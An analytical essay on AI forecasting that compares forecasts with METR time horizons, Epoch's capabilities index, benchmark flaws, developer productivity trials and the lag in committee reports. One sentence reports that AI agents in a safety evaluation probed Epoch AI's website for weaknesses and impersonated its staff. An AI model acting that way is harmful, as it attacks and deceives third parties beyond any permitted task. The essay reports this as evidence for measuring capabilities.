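Most of the predicted events happened late, and only IBM's prediction failed outright. GM expected to put driverless cars into service at scale in about two years, but the industry took seven or eight. Ford allowed five years, and the industry took nine or ten. Doubling Ford's estimate would have come close, but doubling GM's would have given a date around 2021, still much too early.

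These cases refute the broad claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI has consistently surprised experts by advancing quickly. Many well-informed people expected self-driving cars to progress much faster than they did. The cases are also evidence against the idea that experts have a general habit of expecting the present to continue, since people with that habit would have underestimated self-driving cars too.

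The overoptimistic predictions about self-driving cars, radiology and IBM Watson do not excuse the low forecasts for MATH, MMLU or the Mathematical Olympiad, which concerned test scores and did not depend on regulators, sensors or hospital records. Three famous failures also cannot show how often people predict faster progress in AI than actually occurs.

Forecasters underestimated AI on tasks where a good average was enough, and overestimated it on tasks where rare failures mattered most. A language model that solved half the problems in MATH broke the record in 2022, while a car that mishandled one junction in a thousand would be unfit for the road. This pattern rests on few cases, but it gives assessors a reason to ask how much failure each new use allows. Some harmful uses allow a great deal. For example, a criminal who uses AI to look for a way into computer networks can fail at most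 of them and still do serious damage.

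## Which simple forecasting rule would have done better

GM's president, Dan Ammann, and the entrants in Steinhardt's first forecasting contest both relied on continuity. In 2017 Ammann assumed that GM's recent rate of progress would hold, and his forecast for when driverless cars would enter service was too early. The contest entrants expected the record score on the MATH benchmark to nearly double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. The excessive trust in continuity that critics blame is therefore only part of the explanation, because an assessor can also choose the wrong thing to hold constant.

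The choice is between three simple rules, which assume no change, constant growth, or accelerating growth, where the growth rate rises. Individual entrants in the persuasion tournament did not beat the first two, but few of its questions were about AI.

### Nine months of METR's time horizons

METR's measurements allow a direct comparison. METR gives AI models software and research tasks, and times skilled people on the same tasks or estimates how long they would need. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work on its own (METR, 2026).

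METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached 121 minutes in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in late November.

Suppose that a forecaster started from the 60 minutes of February 2025 and wanted a figure for nine months later. In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that rate gives:

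60 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 146 minutes

The table compares this rule with others. Under the gently accelerating rule, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Rule | Forecast for late November 2025 | Measured value (320) divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 minutes | 5.3 |
| Constant growth, doubling every 7 months | 146 minutes | 2.2 |
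| Gently accelerating growth | 149 minutes | 2.1 |
| Constant growth, doubling every 3 to 5 months | 209 to 480 minutes | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Doubling every 89 days | about 500 minutes | 0.6 |

The no-change rule did by far the worst. The constant seven-month rule's forecast was also well below the measured value, and below METR's confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Over nine months, the gently accelerating rule gives almost the same forecast as the constant rule, so this test cannot distinguish them. A five-year test would, because the constant rule produces between eight and nine doublings in that time and the accelerating rule produces more than eighteen.

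The 89-day figure is off by a smaller factor than the seven-month one, but nobody could have used it in February 2025. METR calculated it in January 2026 from models released since 2024, including Opus 4.5 itself. It gives the forecast someone would have made if they had already known how much faster progress would be.

Its advantage is also fragile. METR later corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier ones by less, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If the full cut applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would be 256 minutes. The seven-month forecast would then be too low by a factor of 1.75, and the 89-day forecast too high by a factor of almost two.

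The comparison also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes and Opus 4.5 scored 289, with an interval of 110 to 1,268. The seven-month rule would have predicted 137 for Opus 4.5, within that interval. METR added longer tasks in January 2026 to narrow the interval, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts just 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, where most of 2025's progress took place. The no-change rule still performs poorly despite these uncertainties, but the growth rules are much closer in accuracy than the table suggests.

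The fourth row is the most interesting because a forecaster could have used it at the time. *METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post, notes that METR's original report said the doubling time may have shortened to three to five months in 2024. That estimate rested on six data points, so forecasters had good reason not to rely on it. A forecaster who used the middle of that range anyway would have predicted 285 minutes.

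The faster rate has also done better since. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher says that the long-run rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. The website Globaia puts the longest horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026. Starting from 320 minutes, doubling every 89 days gives about 15 hours by then, while doubling every seven months gives about eight. METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable because its tests contain few tasks that the newest models cannot do. The 17-hour figure is therefore good evidence only that doubling every seven months was too slow.

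### A speed-up followed by a steady rate

METR's series covers mostly programming. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-5 is set at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two straight lines to the best score over time and finds that the fit is best when they meet at 8 April 2024. The best score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

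The speed-up is fairly well supported, but its size and timing are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the new rate is 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate, and the speed-up could have begun at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

The best model scored 127 in April 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. A no-change rule would have predicted 127 for November 2025. The constant-growth rule, which extends the old rate, would have predicted about 141, or about half the actual rise.

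Nobody could have seen the April 2024 bend at the time, because it only appears in the scores of later models. By December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1, the best score was about nine points above the old trend line. The index did not exist yet, but o1's results on the individual benchmarks were public.

Progress has not kept accelerating on this scale. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models of September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The rate estimated from data up to December 2025 also stayed accurate in the following months. Adding growth at that rate to December's best score gives a forecast of 162.7 for 9 June 2026, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5. Someone who had seen the rate almost double in 2024 and expected it to double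 again would have forecast much too high a score.

Epoch AI separately tested eight growth curves on four measures, fitting each curve to early data and checking it against later results. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on the three measures that sped up, though several accelerating curves did nearly as well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion about METR's series alone. Forecasters can tell from such data that progress has sped up, but not yet which curve it will follow over the next ten years.

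Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures where progress did speed up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore reward a model for getting it right. The faster rate may not apply to work that is harder to check.

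### Forecasters who expected acceleration

AI 2027, a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, predicts accelerating progress. In it, AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people during 2027. The AI Futures Project concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, so a change expected to take two months took about three.

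The result depends on the averaging method. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, so the writers preferred to average by category. Like Brooks, they graded their own predictions, but they published the predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet that others can check.

AI 2027's errors differed by subject, so its results can be cited to call the forecast either accurate or too fast. It predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best system reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. For METR's time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from its model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on its graph, which contained an error.

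By the same kind of measure, METR's time horizons grew at about 1.9 times the pace of the seven-month rule in 2025. AI 2027 overestimated progress, but by a somewhat smaller margin. The comparison is rough because the AI 2027 figure covers a different mix of questions, but it gives no reason to think that assuming acceleration was a worse mistake that year than assuming the long-run rate.

Respondents' written reasons in the survey about 2025 show how forecasts came out too low on one test and too high on another. On Cybench, a test made from professional hacking contests, the median forecast was 62 per cent and the best score was 82 per cent. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents stressed how hard the test was instead of extending the existing trend, and that many also expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores. On SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high, some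 argued that scores climb quickly once they enter the steep part of an S-shaped curve, and forecast a figure near the top.

### What scaling laws could not predict

Some researchers had a much better trend than a list of test scores. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. These regularities are called scaling laws. For computing power, when developers divide it well between size and data, the law is approximately:

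L ∝ C^(−0.05)

L is the prediction error and C is the amount of computing. Ten times as much computing reduces the error by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The pattern held over more than a millionfold range. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing.

People want to know whether a model can add, translate or write a program, but the error is an average over all kinds of text, so it may hardly change when a model learns one of these skills. The penalty for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and the probability it gives to those answers rises from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, its penalty on each falls from 4.6 to zero, but its average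 error falls by less than 0.0005.

On tasks with many steps, steady improvement in the steps looks like a sudden new skill in the results. If a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row, and each step succeeds independently, a model that gets 80 per cent of steps right will solve about 1 per cent of the problems. It will solve 12 per cent if it gets 90 per cent of steps right, 36 per cent at 95 per cent, and 82 per cent at 99 per cent. GPT-3 was a real example in 2020. A version with 13 billion weights got three-digit addition right less than 10 per cent of the time, while the full model, with 175 billion, got it right about 80 per cent of the time.

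In 2020, a forecaster who trusted scaling laws had good reason to expect better models but could not have listed what they would be able to do. Extrapolating the trend in a particular skill was no safer, since early scores on the MATH benchmark had pointed to years of slow progress. Scaling laws for next-word prediction were also of little use for forecasting reasoning models, whose gains came largely from a different kind of training and from using more computation to answer each question.

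### How often older technologies jumped

An assessor needs to know how often trends break. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search of 37 technological trends for sudden jumps, each measured by how many years of progress at the previous rate it was worth. Ten jumps were clearly worth more than a century, and another five were clearly worth between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 events departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier record was too unclear to make the departure remarkable.

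Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a break from the earlier trend. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

AI Impacts (2015), whose project page was last updated in 2021, found at least one clear jump in 16 of 38 measures, or 42 per cent. That share overstates how common jumps are, because its researchers deliberately looked at technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. They describe the result as a loose upper bound. They found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or from AlexNet, the neural network whose success at labelling photographs in 2012 started the enthusiasm for deep learning.

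Some of the jumps were foreseeable. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they did not enter the record of Atlantic crossing speeds until they could fly far enough. An observer could have predicted the jump by tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by tracking Atlantic crossings alone. The advisers of 2016 who followed specialised AI systems were like an observer who tracked only the crossings, though the language models of the time offered much less to track than aeroplanes had.

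Extrapolating an accelerating trend can also fail, as ship sizes show. British warships grew faster and faster until the 1860s, along a curve that implied unlimited size by the end of that decade. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of steady growth but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve. The curve then failed completely, and Grace's impression is that nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

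AI's recent speed-up falls far short of Grace's ten-year threshold. Gemini 3 Pro reached its score on Epoch's index only about 1.6 years earlier than the best model would have at the pre-2024 rate. A forecaster who used the history to dismiss a jump would have been right by Grace's threshold, but their forecast would still have been 13 points too low. The jump on MATH is harder to judge because the benchmark was only a year old, too new to have a long trend for comparison.

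### The visible trend and the change

Two of these series allow a rough division of the error between the earlier trend and the speed-up. On Epoch's index, half of the rise from April 2024 to November 2025 continued the earlier rate and half came from the speed-up. METR's horizons doubled 2.4 times between February and November 2025, and the seven-month trend accounts for 1.3 of those doublings, a little over half. With the full 20 per cent correction, the trend's share would be about 60 per cent.

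An assessor who expected no change thus made two errors of similar size, and could have avoided the first by extending the trend. Most of the surveyed and paid forecasters already did this. Their misses came mainly from the second error, or from choosing a trend that would soon stop being informative, such as early MATH scores. It is fair to call that continuity bias only where evidence of the change was available. Some was available by early 2025, in o1's results and METR's six data points, but there was much less in the summer of 2021, apart from scaling laws that did not predict particular skills.

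This division does not work for the official reports of 2016 to 2019. METR's series and Epoch's index did not yet exist, and OpenAI did not publish its scaling laws until 2020. The advisers' most consequential assumption, that each job would need its own AI system, was about the kind of technology, not its rate of improvement. None of the three rules would have corrected it, because each needs a number to extend.

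## Whether rising test scores meant rising usefulness

METR's time horizons and Epoch's index measure what AI systems can do in tests. A government could have forecast both correctly and still misjudged how much work the systems would do. Some writers think people underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests and overestimated how soon that would change work. If so, critics and defenders of cautious forecasts have mostly been arguing about different quantities.

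In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that AI models have become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but useful only at the rate predicted by sceptics. He writes that he too would have overestimated their usefulness. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work.

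Narayanan and Kapoor, who also expect fast progress to have slow effects, attribute the delay to the time people and organisations need to adapt. Patel calls this kind of explanation "cope". He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that a truly capable system would be easier to take on than a new employee because it could read the firm's files in minutes. He thinks current systems cannot learn on the job. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel replies that a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that training a model for each would cost more than it saved.

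The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If organisations are the obstacle, usefulness will probably keep rising slowly. If the obstacle is an ability that models lack, much of the delayed effect could come quickly once they gain it, although Patel thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years.

Revenue forecasts don't fit the view so well. Patel notes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and puts AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. At the end of 2025, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was closer to three orders of magnitude lower. It was almost double the median forecast, so spending on AI also grew faster than people predicted. Prieto found a similar split between test scores and economic measures on Metaculus, but distrusted it.

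### METR's trial of experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment METR ran between February and June 2025 to test whether AI saved programmers time. METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

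The programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on working time | A 100-minute job would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
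| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The economists and machine-learning experts had detailed information about the study and could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast. They were forecasting the effect of existing tools, so they misjudged how useful AI was at the time. METR's own tests were some reason for caution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent time horizon of 60 minutes, so it would probably have failed more than half of two-hour tasks, even on test problems.

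The result applies to a narrow setting. These programmers knew their projects extremely well and had to meet high standards, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that he kept jobs out of the study if they seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. He also thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later.

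METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers were 18 per cent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The new programmers were 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speedups of 5 to 25 per cent depending on the task and the programmer.

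METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The programmers' reluctance shows that they valued AI, but not that it made them faster, since the programmers studied in early 2025 also valued it while it was slowing them down.

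People may also save time without producing much more of value. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. One likely reason is that they were doing extra tasks that AI had made quick, such as building an interactive data display that their project hardly needed. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

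### From code to finished software

A programmer who writes code faster may not finish more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that carry out a whole assignment alone. Using all of them increased a programmer's output to about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are saved sets of related changes, rose by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases of finished software by only 30 per cent.

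Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. If code and human effort have equal weight, a simplified version of their model is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

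The exponent comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. Further gains would have to come from quicker reviewing, or from AI whose work people trust enough to review less.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI might have had more effect.

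### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about whether they have recently used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that use rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, which implies a level of about 10 per cent. By the end of 2025 the figure was 18 per cent, but much of the jump came from a change in November, when the bureau widened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function.

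The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 19.8 per cent in early May 2026 under the new wording. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) puts it at 22 per cent about eight months after the 18 per cent reading. Firms had expected to reach 22 per cent within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper that uses Census data. Their plans at the start of 2025 were also about right. Businesses thus forecast their own use of AI quite well, at least six months ahead, so the overestimates of deployment came mostly from other people.

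Other surveys give much higher figures for the same period. About 41 per cent of American workers said they used generative AI at work, and a survey of executives implied that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI. Allen attributes much of the difference to firm size. Large firms use AI more, and firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of firms but employ only 27 per cent of workers. Yet weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only from 18 to 32 per cent, so how the questions were worded and who was asked must also matter.

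Most of this use is still shallow. More than half of the AI-using firms in the Census data use it in three or fewer business functions. Only 12 per cent of workers used generative AI daily. The Japanese report *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (@IT, 2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. The survey found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent had seen no effect on productivity between 2023 and 2025.

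### What a benchmark score can hide

Flaws in the tests explain some of the gap between test scores and usefulness at work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software faults, and a system solves a problem if its repair passes tests that it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of them. In one, a repair could pass only if it included a function whose name the problem description did not give.

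About 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark, are flawed, so a system that had never seen the answers would struggle to score above 84 per cent. The forecasters' median prediction for 2025, 88 per cent, proved too high, perhaps partly because they trusted the benchmark too much.

Training on the answers inflates scores. The test's problems come from public code that AI companies also use as training data. For some problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details from the problem description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

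OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The best models' score on its public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. If so, a system that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

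A benchmark with no mistakes can still mislead, because its tasks are usually self-contained and easy for a computer to mark. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) accepts that systems do worse on real work than on tests, a gap it calls a "messiness tax", but suggests that the tax may be constant. If a system can handle real tasks only an eighth as long as the ones it handles in tests, its usefulness trails its test results by three doublings, which is 21 months if time horizons double every seven months and a year if they double every four. Real-world ability would then grow as fast as test scores, but with a delay. Patel claims that it grows more slowly. METR's two experiments fit the constant tax, since the returning programmers went from slower with AI to probably faster in less than a year, but ten people are too few to settle the question.

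### Harder tests and real work

Researchers also built tests that they expected to last. When FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, described this as "completely saturating" the test.

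ARC-AGI-3 measures whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September the foundation scored Astra at 62.7 per cent with its standard software, and at 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation had not published these environments, so training on the answers is a less likely explanation for the high scores than it was for SWE-bench.

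By then systems were also doing work that nobody had designed as a test. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was writing about 4 per cent of all commits on GitHub. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Latent Space's writers tried Astra on every practical task they could think of and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. OpenAI sells the model, and Latent Space's writers were enthusiasts with early access, so their claims deserve less weight than a trial.

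In November, Epoch AI reported testing six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which scored highest on its capabilities index. By then, AI systems had closed most of the gap with people on mathematics tests and unfamiliar puzzles, and had probably begun to save experienced programmers time. But they still could not do a whole job to an employer's standard, and there was little sign of extra output in companies' accounts or in the use of new apps.

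### Which quantity a government needs

A ministry planning for unemployment needs to know how many hours AI saves, what firms do with those hours and whether they employ fewer people as a result. A forecast of job losses based on lines of code would have been far too high. The share of firms using AI is not a much better guide, because it counts a shop that drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same as a bank that has reorganised a department. Allen recommends the survey of individuals for measuring how many people use AI at work, and treats the 78 per cent figure as an upper bound on access to it. The ministry should still follow tests of learning on the job, since Patel's argument implies that progress there would speed up everything else.

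An agency responsible for misuse needs to know what AI systems are capable of, because a criminal can use them without an employer reorganising work or a reviewer approving the result. In October 2026, during an outside company's safety evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. At the time, no model was good enough to be an Epoch employee, according to Epoch's own test. The agency should therefore measure what a system can do with the best available software around it, even if few customers use it that way. For Astra on ARC-AGI-3, this means using the score of 99.9 per cent rather than 62.7 per cent.

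## Why reports drafted by committee lag behind AI systems

Few governments can test AI systems themselves. Most learn what the systems can do from reports that expert panels write and review over many months, while the systems keep improving. A report that was accurate when its writers stopped collecting evidence can mislead someone who reads it a year later. That reader is in effect relying on a forecast of no change, even if nobody on the panel believed that forecast. Delay can therefore look like continuity bias, and a critic has to distinguish the two.

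### How quickly a description goes out of date

Suppose that time horizons double every d months and that a report's evidence is t months old. The best systems it describes then have this share of the current horizon:

share = 2^(−t/d)

If time horizons double every four months, a report published six months after its cut-off describes systems with about 35% of the current horizon. A year after publication, the evidence is 18 months old and the figure is about 4%. The table also includes METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months.

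| Age of the evidence | Share of the current horizon, doubling every 4 months | Share, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1/1.4 | 1/1.2 |
| 6 months | 1/2.8 | 1/1.8 |
| 12 months | 1/8 | 1/3.3 |
| 18 months | 1/23 | 1/5.9 |

Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, or 21 points in 18 months, which is a little less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That is a large gap for a minister to be unaware of, even though a factor of 23 does not mean that systems have become 23 times as useful.

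In this example, drafting takes six of the 18 months, and the other 12 pass between publication and the next edition. Halving the drafting time would raise the worst share from 1/23 to about 1/13. Publishing a new edition every six months would raise it to 1/8.

### Where the months go

Writers have to stop adding evidence at some point, because reviewers cannot check a text that keeps changing. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety agreed to support the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and Bengio chaired the 96 experts who produced it. They finished writing the first edition on 5 December 2024, and it came out the next month. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026 (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International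 AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Both editions were thus about two months out of date when published.

Peer review adds time before publication. Outside specialists read early drafts of the second edition. A combined draft then went to experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior advisers, and to nearly 50 companies and civil-society groups. The research a panel cites may also have been slow to appear. The latest AI Impacts survey, for example, took 21 months to be published.

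Some documents also need clearance, which is slower than review because a party that must clear a text can block it. Governments approve Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summaries line by line. The governments' nominees on Bengio's panel could only give technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. That is probably one reason they could publish within two months.

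Agreeing on wording also takes time, but it mainly makes the report less informative. The first edition's experts disagreed about the pace of progress, so they wrote that advances in the coming months and years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid", a forecast that almost no outcome could prove wrong.

A panel that relies on published work also has to wait for companies to publish. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023, so a panel writing that winter would have been behind however fast it worked. The wait may be growing. Inc. Russia describes a letter to the British prime minister from the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the letter, published on 30 November 2026, they warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never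 release some of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed the second edition of Bengio's report, and their staff may have known about stronger unreleased systems, but the report summarised public evidence.

Infrequent updates usually cause the largest delay. The US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the government, has traditionally published its *Global Trends* outlook only once every four years.

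### The International AI Safety Report

OpenAI announced test results for o3 on 20 December 2024, fifteen days after writing ended on the first edition. In an added chair's note, Bengio reported that o3 was much stronger than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It had also achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

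The note made up for most of the delay caused by the cut-off, but only for test scores, because OpenAI had released no information about how o3 performed in real use.

The wait for the second edition mattered more. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the panel's chair and lead writers, recall in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models were a recent development with uncertain implications when the first edition appeared. By October 2025, millions of people were using them daily. The best 50 per cent time horizon had risen from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. By late November, Claude Opus 4.5 had raised it to about seven times the January figure on METR's older set of tasks. Anyone still relying on the first edition that winter was therefore about as far behind as a four-month doubling time implies.

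The panel behind the *International AI Safety Report 2025* responded to this lag by publishing shorter updates between editions. In his foreword to the first update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Bengio conceded that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November 2025.

Even the first update gave some low figures. It put the best models at "over 60%" on SWE-bench Verified, although a developer had already reported 74.5 per cent. The panel took its figure from Epoch AI, an independent source, so the figure was less current but did not rely on a company's account of its own product.

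In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report refers to tasks of "multiple hours". Both statements can be true, because the tasks a model completes half the time are much longer than those it completes reliably. But an official who read only the report would come away with a very different picture of AI capabilities from one who read only the press release.

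According to Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, the second edition also cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete doubled every seven months. At that rate, they could manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. But the panel's own October update had reported a rise from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, which implies doubling in less than four and a half months. From half an hour at the cut-off, task length would reach six hours at the end of 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and in early 2027 if it doubled every four.

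Delay is a partial excuse, because METR published its faster estimate for recent models in January 2026, after the cut-off. The seven-month rate was also a defensible choice because it was based on more models and a longer period. But the writers already had evidence of the faster rate, and they emphasized the slower one.

### A law, two sets of ratings and a long-range outlook

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, so software for screening job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter almost none. It had no rules for general-purpose models. GPT-3 had been public for about ten months by then, so slow drafting only partly explains the omission. The Commission had also assumed, like the advisers of 2016, that each system would have one job.

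ChatGPT was only part of the reason the EU rewrote its proposed AI Act. Member states had begun adding provisions on general-purpose AI in late 2021. Their common position, agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, left most of the details for the Commission to settle later. The European Parliament added specific duties for developers of these models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed the final rules that December. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, 52 months after the proposal.

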